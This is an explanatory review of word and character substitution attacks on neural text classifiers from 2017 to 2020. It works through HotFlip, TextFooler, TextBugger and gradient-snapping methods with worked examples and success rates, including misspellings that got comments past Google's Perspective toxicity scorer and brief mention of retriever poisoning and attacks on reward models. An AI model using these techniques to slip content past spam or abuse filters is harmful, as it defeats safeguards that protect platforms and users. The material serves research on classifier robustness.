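# Word and character substitution attacks on neural text classifiers, 2017 to 2020

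## What is a word or character substitution attack?

A word or character substitution attack changes a few letters or words in a text so that a neural text classifier gives it the wrong label, although a person would still give it the right one. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) show that changing one letter can be enough. Their classifier sorted news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It labelled an item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a township in South Africa, as World, with 57% confidence. When the researchers changed "mood" to "mooP" in the phrase "a mood of optimism", the label became Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. The classifier was not very confident in its original label for that item, but changing "opposition" to "oBposition" also moved a second item, on the British politician Gordon Brown, from World with 75% confidence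 to Business with 94%.

An *adversarial example* is an input altered in a way that makes a model err but is meant to leave the correct label unchanged. The *target model* is the classifier under attack. Companies use text classifiers to block spam, flag abusive comments and sort customer reviews, so some people have an incentive to make them assign the wrong label.

### How a text reaches the classifier

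A text classifier is a function F that takes a text x and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score for each label. A neural network computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into units called tokens and converts them into a sequence of vectors. The designer decides whether a token is a character, a word or part of a word.

A character-level model represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for that character and 0 everywhere else. A word-level model does the same with a vocabulary of words, so its vectors are far longer. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used a vocabulary of 18,765 words for one collection of single-sentence film reviews. One-hot vectors also carry no information about meaning, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "Thursday".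 An embedding layer therefore replaces each one with a shorter vector of real numbers (300 of them in Kim's network), and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But words with similar contexts can differ in meaning. In the pretrained vectors that Kim started from, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", so using such vectors to find synonyms can turn up antonyms.

A word-level model has a finite vocabulary, which can't include every possible misspelling. There are nearly 12 million possible strings of five letters alone. The model maps every string outside its vocabulary to a single "unknown" token, which has one vector. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) and *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) both describe attacks that exploit this by misspelling words. A person who sees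 "a special place in my herat" will read "heart". If "herat" is not in the vocabulary, the model receives the same vector as for any other unknown string, and the prediction loses whatever "heart" contributed to it.

Character-level models need no unknown token because they compute a vector for any string. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this makes them more likely to go wrong under small changes, since an altered word can get a vector close to that of a different word. In their network, the vector for "loral", made from "local", was close to those for "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the five nearest words. Their examples don't measure how common this is, because they chose to show words for which the original had dropped out of the list.

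Subword models fall between word-level and character-level models. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, some of which are whole words and some fragments. It splits a word missing from this vocabulary into fragments that are in it. *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning* (2023) credits this scheme with making BERT more robust to words outside its vocabulary. That is fair for rare or compound words, because their fragments often carry some of the meaning, but a deliberate misspelling can split into fragments unrelated to the word the writer intended.

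### The target models

Most attacks from these years targeted the same few models. The simplest is the word-level convolutional network, usually in Kim's version. It slides a set of filters along the sentence, and at each position a filter computes one number from a window of h words, c = f(w · x + b), where x is the window's word vectors laid end to end, w and b are learned weights, and f is a fixed non-linear function. The network keeps only the largest number each filter produces. Kim used 100 filters for each window width of 3, 4 and 5 words, so the final layer computes label probabilities from 300 numbers, each of which comes from one short stretch of text. A word in mid-sentence falls within twelve of these windows, so replacing it can change many of the 300 numbers at once.

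A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes tokens in order and keeps a running state, so earlier words can affect how it processes later ones. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the attack TextFooler, used an LSTM that processes the text in both directions. The target in HotFlip combined a convolutional layer, which built a vector for each word from its characters, with an LSTM, which processed those vectors in order.

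BERT differs from both in how much training it receives before the classification task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia as a *masked language model*. Such a model learns to predict hidden words from the words around them. To make it a classifier, one adds an output layer and continues training all the parameters on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The output layer takes the vector that BERT computes for a special marker at the front of the text. For a task with two labels, this layer adds only 1,536 weights to the 110 million parameters of the smaller BERT model.

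Fine-tuned BERT was also more accurate than the older classifiers. Before any attack, it correctly classified 86.0% of the short film reviews that Jin and colleagues used, compared with 80.7% for the LSTM and 78.0% for the convolutional network. Hardly anyone had attacked BERT on text classification when they wrote, so it was unclear whether its higher accuracy would also make it more resistant to attack.

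The same datasets recur as well. Jin and colleagues give these average lengths:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | single-sentence film reviews | positive, negative | 20 |
| AG's News | titles and descriptions of news articles | four topics | 43 |
| Yelp | customer reviews | positive, negative | 152 |
| IMDB | longer film reviews | positive, negative | 215 |
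| SNLI | sentence pairs based on image captions | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 8 |

In SNLI, unlike the other datasets in the table, the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the length of the hypothesis. Length matters a good deal for an attacker because one changed word is an eighth of an SNLI hypothesis but less than half a per cent of an average IMDB review, and the review also has many more places to try a change.

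### The attack as a search problem

Jin and colleagues write the task down in one line. Given a text x, find a text x' such that

F(x') ≠ F(x) and Sim(x', x) ≥ ε.

An attacker can easily check the first condition by submitting x' and looking at the label. The second condition is needed because the first is trivial to meet without it. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of "this was a good movie". If "good" is changed to "bad", a sentiment classifier should change its label, so the attack hasn't caused an error. Sim is a measure of how close the two texts are, and ε is the lowest value that the attacker accepts. A common choice is the *sentence similarity score*, the cosine between the vectors that an encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, assigns to the two texts. This score is a proxy for human judgement, and researchers disagree about how good a proxy it is.

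A minimum similarity score is a *constraint*, a rule that an altered text must satisfy to count as valid. Another constraint is that a replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) follow an earlier framework and describe every attack by its goal, its constraints, the changes it allows, and its *search method*, which decides which allowed changes to try and combine. They observe that many attacks with different names differ in only one of these parts. A new attack may therefore score higher because its search is cleverer, or only because its constraints are looser.

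### What the attacker knows and wants

A *white-box attack* can read the target model's parameters and compute its gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes with each number in the input. HotFlip uses these gradients to choose its letter substitutions. A *black-box attack* can only submit texts and read the label and confidence scores that come back. Anyone using a commercial service over the internet has only this access, and each *query* (a submitted text) may cost money. Li and colleagues point out that such services limit free use. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review when attacking BERT.

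If the service returns only a label, the attack is called a *hard-label attack* and is much harder to carry out. An attacker who sees scores can tell that a change has cut the model's confidence from 90% to 60% and build on it, but one who sees only labels would take the same change for a failure. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, attack that, and try the results on the real target. This method depends on *transferability*, the degree to which texts altered to fool one model also fool another.

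People were attacking text classifiers from all of these positions before neural networks became dominant in the field. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave a simulated spammer complete knowledge of a naive Bayes filter, a statistical model that in effect adds up a weight for each word. The spammer could replace up to 20 words in a message with synonyms. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and 408 after it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of complete knowledge unrealistic. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they studied an attacker who learns only whether the filter has blocked a test message, which amounts to a hard-label attack. Their attacker added words typical of legitimate email instead of swapping any. Adding 30 such words got half of the blocked spam through, but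 an attacker without any feedback needed up to 150.

The nearest forerunner is *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, from February 2017. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested handmade misspellings on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, guided only by its scores. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one comment's score from 84% to 20%, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. The paper reports nine phrases, all from the service's own demonstration page, so it shows that such misspellings can work but not how often. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and adding "not" before "stupid" lowered the score only to 83%. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which focuses on this weakness with negation, reports that the service has not significantly improved since.

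A *targeted attack* must produce one particular wrong label, while an *untargeted attack* succeeds with any wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two labels, as in film reviews marked positive or negative, because only one label is wrong. They differ on AG's News, which has four topics. The attack on the Soweto item was untargeted, so Sports would have counted as a success just as Science/Technology did.

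### How researchers count success

*After-attack accuracy* is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has tried to alter each of them. The *success rate* is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an alteration that changes the label. Papers often report only one of the two, but converting is simple:

success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy.

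Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack's success rate is (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9 = 85.0%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT classified 909 correctly before the attack and 136 after it, so the attack changed the label of 773 out of 909. The calculation excludes the 91 reviews that BERT had wrong from the start. The same result can be reported as a fall of 77.3 percentage points, which sounds milder, and the two figures are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

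A third measure, the *perturbation rate*, is the percentage of words in a text that the attack changes. (Attacks on characters often count characters instead; HotFlip could change at most 10% of them.) On IMDB, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length. On AG's News, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. That is a success rate of 86.7%, almost the same as on IMDB, but TextFooler had to change 22.0% of the words to achieve it.

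## Why can an attack on images not be run on text?

Attacks on images came first, and most early attacks on text were attempts to adapt them. The standard image attack changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Words and letters can't be changed by such small amounts, so researchers had to find out which parts of the method still worked on text.

### The fast gradient sign method

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, J, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. A white-box attacker can keep the parameters fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel instead. The result is the gradient ∇J, which has one entry per pixel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use it to make an adversarial image in a single step:

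x' = x + ε · sign(∇J).

This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Suppose a classifier labels a three-pixel image x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 1.1 and outputs "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here s = 1.00 − 0.60 + 0.80 − 1.10 = 0.10, so the output is "cat", which is correct. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient is about (−0.95, +1.43, −0.48), with signs (−, +, −). For ε = 0.02, the attack produces x' = (0.48, 0.22, 0.78). The score is now 0.96 − 0.66 + 0.78 − 1.10 = −0.02, so the output is "dog", although each pixel has changed by only 2% of the range from black to white.

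The score fell by 0.12, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (2 + 3 + 1). Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for n pixels with weights of average size m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With 3,000 pixels and weights of the same average size, the shift would be 120. An ordinary image produces scores that large less easily because its positive and negative terms partly cancel, while the attack's terms all change the score in the same direction. In the paper's best-known example, ε = 0.007 is enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. A change of that size is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

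The limit on each pixel is a norm bound. A norm measures the size of a change, and the one used here, L∞ or the max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) study a stronger attack that takes many small steps under the same bound, *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ))).

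Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. In the three-pixel example with α = 0.01, two steps produce the same image as before. A third would produce (0.47, 0.23, 0.77), which the projection would return to (0.48, 0.22, 0.78). Repeating the step doesn't help there because the gradient of a linear score has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network the signs can change between steps, so recomputing them helps. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

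*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. For the three-pixel classifier, the shortest route to s = 0 changes the pixels by about (−0.014, +0.021, −0.007), in proportion to their weights. For a network, DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, takes the shortest step to it, and repeats until the label changes.

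### Where the method breaks down

An image attack such as FGSM can change each pixel by ε and still produce an image, but changing a letter's vector by ε doesn't produce another letter. Suppose an alphabet has three letters, with one-hot vectors a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 might turn a into (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which isn't a letter. Replacing a with b means changing two entries by 1 each. Every substitution therefore has a max norm of exactly 1, so a max-norm bound allows all substitutions if it is at least 1 and none if it is smaller.

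In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to a character-level network that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The attack moved a description of a Suzuki motorcycle from Means of Transportation to Company, but it also turned "is a dual purpose motorcycle" into "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcyclec". When they changed only the characters with the largest gradients, the result still contained misspellings such as "purboce" and "matorcycle", which a reader could decipher but could hardly miss.

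Word vectors have real-number entries, so an attack can change them by a small amount. But the result is almost never exactly the vector of another word, because the vocabulary occupies only a finite number of points in that space.

An attacker who gets past this still has no norm bound to rely on. For images, the bound is a rough substitute for human judgement. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is large enough to see, and argued that people could still read them. Mądry and colleagues describe better measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research. Still, if ε is small enough, a person will not notice the change and the correct label will stay the same. No bound on text gives that assurance. The nearest equivalent is substituting a lookalike character, such as the digit 1 for a lower-case l, as Liang and colleagues did.

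Wang and colleagues find that each of the usual norms fails differently for text. L0 counts changed elements, which in text are words. Replacing "film" with "movie" and replacing "good" with "bad" both have an L0 of 1, though only the second reverses the correct label of a review. They consider L∞ hard to calculate when an altered word is missing from the dictionary. Using the vector of the "unknown" token for such words would make a readable misspelling as far from the original as an unreadable one.

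Distance between word vectors doesn't separate harmless replacements from harmful ones either, because antonyms such as "good" and "bad" can be close neighbours.

### Moving a word vector and finding a real word

Researchers could still use the gradient as a direction and then look for a real word that lay roughly that way. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) did this in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their target was an LSTM that classified film reviews, with a dictionary of 10,000 words and a vector of 128 numbers for each. At a chosen position i, the attack replaces the word vector xᵢ with the vector z from the dictionary that minimises

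‖sign(xᵢ − z) − sign(gᵢ)‖,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the model's output for the current label with respect to xᵢ. The chosen word therefore differs from the old one, in as many of the 128 coordinates as possible, in the direction that lowers the model's confidence. The attack repeats this at other positions until the label changes.

The model had classified all 2,000 training reviews correctly, and this attack made it misclassify every one. It changed an average of 9.18 words per review, out of 71.06, or about 13%. The resulting texts were poor. "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The formula compares signs but not distances, so the replacement can come from anywhere in the dictionary and need not fit the sentence. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021)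 makes the same criticism. Most readers would probably still call that sentence negative. But the procedure could put nine words like "Excellent" into a 71-word review, and a reader might then reasonably change their judgment of the review, as the model did. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

*Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adapts the image attack more directly, applying FGSM or DeepFool to the word vectors of a text and then replacing each altered vector with the nearest real word. According to the abstract, the resulting texts are "very high-quality" and differ from the originals by only a few words. The authors withdrew the paper two days after posting it, saying that it lacked "some crucial details" and that they would resubmit a full version.

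A small example shows why snapping a perturbed vector to the nearest word vector tends to fail. Suppose that word vectors have two numbers, that "film" is at (0, 0) and its nearest neighbour "movie" is at (0.5, −0.2), and that the gradient of the loss at "film" is (1, 3). Both components are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.4 moves the vector to (0.4, 0.4). That point is 0.57 from "film" and 0.61 from "movie", so snapping returns it to "film" and the text is unchanged.

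With ε = 0.5, the vector moves to (0.5, 0.5), which is slightly closer to "movie" than to the original word, so the word does change. According to the gradient, the move to (0.5, 0.5) should raise the loss by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0, but the move to "movie" changes it by 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.1. The attack has therefore lowered the loss and made the model a little more confident in the correct label.

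The same problem arises in 300 dimensions. If the closest other word is at distance d, any step shorter than d/2 leaves the original word nearest, so the text doesn't change. A longer step can change the word, but the gradient is a reliable guide to the loss only near the starting point. FGSM also moves every word in the text by the same distance, so words with close neighbours change and isolated ones don't, regardless of how much they matter to the prediction. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) write in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* that replacing all the tokens with their nearest neighbours gives "word-salad outputs". The remedy they describe is to replace words one at a time, starting with those to which the model is most sensitive, and stop as soon as the label changes.

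Another remedy is to restrict the direction of the step. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) allows only movements towards existing words, mainly so that researchers can interpret the perturbations used in training. Some of these movements could be turned back into text. In one case, changing "this" to "that" moved a prediction from negative to positive. The paper reports that earlier methods without the restriction hardly ever yielded such texts.

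### A direct test of snapping

Li and colleagues compared both snapping methods with the white-box version of their own attack, TextBugger, which ranks words by gradient and then misspells or replaces them one at a time. These are the results for an LSTM that correctly classified 90.7% of IMDB reviews before any attack:

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing random words | 0.8% | 10% |
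| FGSM, then nearest word | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| DeepFool, then nearest word | 26.3% | 3.6% |
| TextBugger | 86.7% | 6.9% |

The same test covered three models (logistic regression, Kim's convolutional network and the LSTM) on two datasets, MR and IMDB. The snapping methods succeeded on 24% to 41% of texts, and TextBugger on 80% to 95%. In each of the six combinations, TextBugger was at least 54 percentage points ahead of the better snapping method. Snapping did far better than random changes, so some of the information in the gradient evidently survives snapping.

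The results for logistic regression suggest that snapping itself causes much of the attack's failure on text. For a linear model, no change within the max-norm bound raises the loss more than the one FGSM makes. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On text, FGSM with snapping succeeded against logistic regression only 32.4% of the time on MR and 41.1% on IMDB.

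Part of TextBugger's lead may come from having more changes to choose from, since it can misspell words while the snapping methods have to choose real ones. Li and colleagues also had to build the snapping attacks themselves, following a paper withdrawn for missing details. Better settings might have raised those attacks' scores, but probably not enough to close a gap of 54 points. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) also describes this family of attacks as efficient but with a poor success rate.

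### Using the gradient only to find important words

Adding the gradient to the text had garbled it, so Liang and colleagues instead used the gradient to find the phrases that mattered most. In each training text, they marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients and counted a word as "hot" if it contained at least three of them. They then used the most frequent hot phrases in each category as candidates to insert into other texts. For Building, the top three were "historic", "building" and "church". They ran the same calculation on the text under attack to find where to change it.

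Inserting "historic" before "principal stock exchange of Uganda" changed the classifier's label for an entry from Company (99.7% confidence) to Building (88.6%). Misspelling "film" as "flim" changed another entry's label from Film to Company. To test whether people noticed such changes, the researchers gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered. The students classified 94.8% of the altered texts correctly and 94.2% of the originals. When asked to point out alterations, they marked 240 places, 12 of them correctly.

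That is good evidence that the correct label survived, but weaker evidence that the meaning did, because some insertions were invented facts. In a text about a light aircraft, the researchers inserted the false claim that it had appeared in a romantic film directed by Cameron Crowe. The classifier then labelled the text Film, although a reader would still say it is about an aircraft. The researchers made the changes partly by hand, at about 15 minutes per text, so the study provides little evidence about what an automatic attack would produce.

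In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta (2017) automated the process. They define a word's contribution as how much removing it lowers the model's confidence. Because removing each word of a long review in turn is slow, they use the gradient to approximate this. Their attack starts with the word that contributes most. It may delete an adverb or insert one before an adjective, but otherwise it replaces the word with one from a prepared list. The list contains synonyms, typos that are real words ("god" for "good"), and genre-specific film keywords. "Hilarious", for example, is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film.

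On IMDB, the attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%, or to 57.31% without the genre keywords. The drop to 32.55% probably understates the attack's effect, because the algorithm tries to change the model's label even when that label is wrong. It changed the model's label for 90.64% of all reviews, so it must have corrected some that the model had misclassified. Some edits may also have changed a review's correct label. In one positive review, "this one is a real winner" became "this one is a real whiner".

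### What carries over from images

An attack on text can have the same goal as an attack on images. Mądry and colleagues define that goal as finding the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss, and for text the allowed perturbations can be a list of substitutions. The search is harder, because a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰, and an attacker can't move through them in small steps.

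Gradients are still useful for choosing what to change in a text. HotFlip uses them to estimate the effect of changing one particular letter into another, so it never has to convert an altered vector to the nearest real letter. An attacker without gradients can blank out each word in turn and measure the change in the classifier's confidence score. When Liang and colleagues compared the two ways of finding hot phrases in the training data, about 80% of the results were the same. *TextGrad* (2022) later brought full projected gradient descent back to text, optimising the positions and the replacement words together, with an extra term in the loss to keep the text fluent.

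L0 can still be used to limit how much of a text an attack may alter, though it can't show whether a change is harmless. The perturbation rate is L0 divided by the number of words. Transferability also applies to text. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different image models often misclassify the same adversarial example, even when they have different architectures or training data. Li and colleagues found the same for text when texts they had altered to fool models on their own computers also fooled commercial online services.

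## How does HotFlip use gradients to choose a letter or word?

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in December 2017, starts from the list of real letters and uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each one replaced the current letter. Snapping attacks instead move a word's vector first and then look for a real word.

### Scoring one flip

Flipping a letter from a to b changes two entries of the one-hot vector at that position: the one for a falls from 1 to 0, and the one for b rises from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the flip as a vector v with −1 in the first place, +1 in the second and 0 everywhere else in the text. The gradient ∇J records how fast the loss J rises with each entry, so the estimated effect of the flip is

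∇J · v = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

Suppose the alphabet has three letters, the text has an a at some position, and the gradient there is 0.2 for a, 0.9 for b and −0.4 for c. Changing a to b has an estimated effect of 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7. Changing a to c has an estimated effect of −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, which would make the model more confident in the correct label. The best flip at this position is therefore a to b. HotFlip does this subtraction for every letter at every position and picks the flip with the largest result.

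The gradient has an entry for b even though the text has no b at that position. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that looking up a symbol's vector gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all the vectors. The multiplication has a derivative for every symbol in the table, including absent ones. The estimate therefore also equals (e_b − e_a) · g, where e_a and e_b are the two symbols' vectors and g is the gradient with respect to the vector at that position.

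Unlike snapping, HotFlip estimates how a substitution will change the loss before making it. In the earlier example, snapping replaced "film" with "movie" and lowered the loss. HotFlip would have given "movie" a score of −0.1 and looked for another word.

HotFlip computes all the scores with one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible flips, so finding their exact effects would take 13,800 forward passes.

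### When the estimate is wrong

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the original text. HotFlip assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the new letter, which is true only if the loss is linear along that path. Suppose the loss changes by 0.7t − t² as t goes from 0 (the letter a) to 1 (the letter b). At t = 0 the slope is 0.7, as in the three-letter example. At t = 0.1 the loss has risen by 0.06, close to the 0.07 that the slope predicts, but at t = 1 it has fallen by 0.3 instead of rising by the predicted 0.7. HotFlip can't take a smaller step, where the prediction would be more accurate, because there is no letter between a and b.

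*GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that language models handle badly, attributes errors in such estimates to this distance. It therefore searches only a small region around the current token.

Later methods for automated prompt search, such as *AutoPrompt* (2020), reused HotFlip's estimate. Researchers have also measured its accuracy, mostly on tasks other than classification and with tokens instead of letters. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) tested it on a retriever, a model that picks passages to match a search query. The estimate ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time but put it in the top ten 58% of the time, which is far better than chance with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. These results suggest using the estimate to draw up a shortlist and then running the model on each candidate.

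Cardoso and colleagues looked for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient estimate ranked highest. Within that sample, higher-ranked swaps were hardly more likely to help, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

For letters, the evidence is indirect. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier of toxic comments. They added a step to HotFlip that shortlists flips by gradient and then runs the model on many of them. This version needed an average of 3.2 flips to change a label, compared with 4.5 for the best version without the extra step, but it took nearly three times as long per comment. Much of the gain came from comments full of repeated profanities, which take many flips to disguise. On the other 85% of comments,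 the averages were 1.7 and 2.2. HotFlip's errors therefore added some flips, but on average fewer than one per comment for that 85%.

### Insertions, deletions and longer sequences

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips. To turn "mood" into "moxod", it flips the third letter from o to x, the fourth from d to o, and the fifth from a blank to d. A deletion shifts letters the other way. To turn "mood" into "mod", HotFlip flips the third letter from o to d and the fourth from d to a blank. It estimates the effect of an insertion or deletion by adding up the estimated effects of the flips in the chain.

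A longer chain of flips could get a higher total merely because it changes more entries. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the total by the length of the change vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. Suppose a single flip has an estimated effect of 0.7 and the three-flip insertion a total of 1.0. The flip then scores 0.7/√2 = 0.49 and the insertion 1.0/√6 = 0.41, so HotFlip chooses the flip.

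One change is often not enough to fool the classifier, and the best first change may not belong to the best pair. Suppose flip A scores 0.7 and flip B scores 0.6, but the best follow-up adds 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. A greedy search would choose A and reach 0.8, although starting with B would reach 1.1. HotFlip uses a *beam search*, which keeps the b highest-scoring sequences of flips at every step and extends each one. It recomputes the gradient after every change, so the score for the second flip takes the first into account.

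With a beam of 10 and 5 flips, HotFlip needs about 10 × 5 = 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible change at every step would take about 10 × 5 × 200 × 70 = 700,000 forward passes for the same 200-character text. Even if a backward pass takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, HotFlip uses less than a thousandth of the computation of the exact method. It was therefore fast enough to produce altered texts during training, as a defence.

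### Results on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their character-level network, a CharCNN-LSTM, on a tenth of the AG's News test set, or about 760 items. They used a beam width of 10 and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters in an item. The attack could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that would be more likely to change the meaning. For example, "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon".

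An attack can succeed even if the model only slightly favors the wrong label, so the researchers also used a stricter test that required the model to give the wrong label with at least 90% confidence. HotFlip still succeeded on more than 90% of the items. A greedy search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high. A black-box attack that tried random letter changes also did worse, but it was a weak comparison because it didn't try to find the important words first.

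When HotFlip only had to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label to 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight letters in a 200-character item. The single-letter examples about Soweto and Gordon Brown are therefore unusual. A reader would probably notice eight typos in a short news item, though crowd workers labelled altered items almost as accurately as the originals. About 80% of the changes were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

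Changing one letter can matter so much because it can move a word's vector close to those of other words, as with "loral". The nearest words to "taln", made from "talk", were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". Those nearest to "owered", made from "lowered", included "powered" and "empowered", which suggest the opposite direction. Those nearest to "actr", made from "actor", were "act", "acting", "actress" and "acts", which are still on the same topic.

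The network's architecture helps explain this. Its filters are six characters wide, so a single window can cover a whole short word, and changing any letter can change the filter's output. The later layers receive only the resulting vector, not the spelling, so an altered word can affect them much as a different word would.

### Flipping whole words

On a word-level model, the calculation is the same, with an entry for each word in the vocabulary instead of each letter. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on Kim's convolutional network, trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences came from SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. To preserve the meaning, the attack could make a replacement only if it met three constraints:

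- The cosine similarity between the two words' vectors had to be above 0.8.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The original could not be a stop word (a common function word such as "the"), and the replacement could not be another form of the same word.

With one or two flips, the attack succeeded on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. In one, it replaced "good" with "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". In another, it replaced "nice" with "wonderful". Both reviews are still plainly negative to a reader, but the stronger praise changed the model's label.

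The low figure is due more to the constraints than to the gradient. Suppose a sentence has ten words that the attack may replace, each with four permitted substitutes. An attacker could simply try all 40 single-word changes. Gradients save a great deal of work when there are 13,800 options, but much less when there are 40, and they can't help if none of the 40 changes would alter the label. Under strict meaning constraints, the hard part is finding enough acceptable substitutes, which doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

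Results from less constrained attacks fit this reading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) used HotFlip to measure how informative a sentiment model's gradients were, without trying to preserve meaning, and replacing one token changed the label of 31.7% of texts. It also shows that someone can alter a model so that its gradients mislead the attack. Changing the label of a similar share of texts, 31.4%, then took two replacements. The tests on the two sentiment models differ in more than their constraints, so the gap between 2% and 31.7% is only a rough guide to the constraints' effect.

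Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models because they are rare, but they probably underestimated the threat. TextFooler later achieved an 85% success rate against BERT on IMDB without using gradients, changing about 13 words per review. Those reviews are far longer than SST sentences, and the success rate doesn't measure whether the changes preserved meaning. Still, a test limited to two flips clearly misses much of what word substitution can do.

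More recent evidence on the value of gradients is mixed, even without strict constraints. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared HotFlip's swaps with swaps proposed by a masked language model, which needs no access to the target. Both methods always succeeded against a retriever, but HotFlip needed an average of 16 edits and the masked language model 34. Against a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, HotFlip needed 94 edits and the masked language model 49.

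### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip needs the target classifier's parameters and runs a new search for every text. Gil and colleagues removed both limitations by training a second network to predict which flip HotFlip would make.

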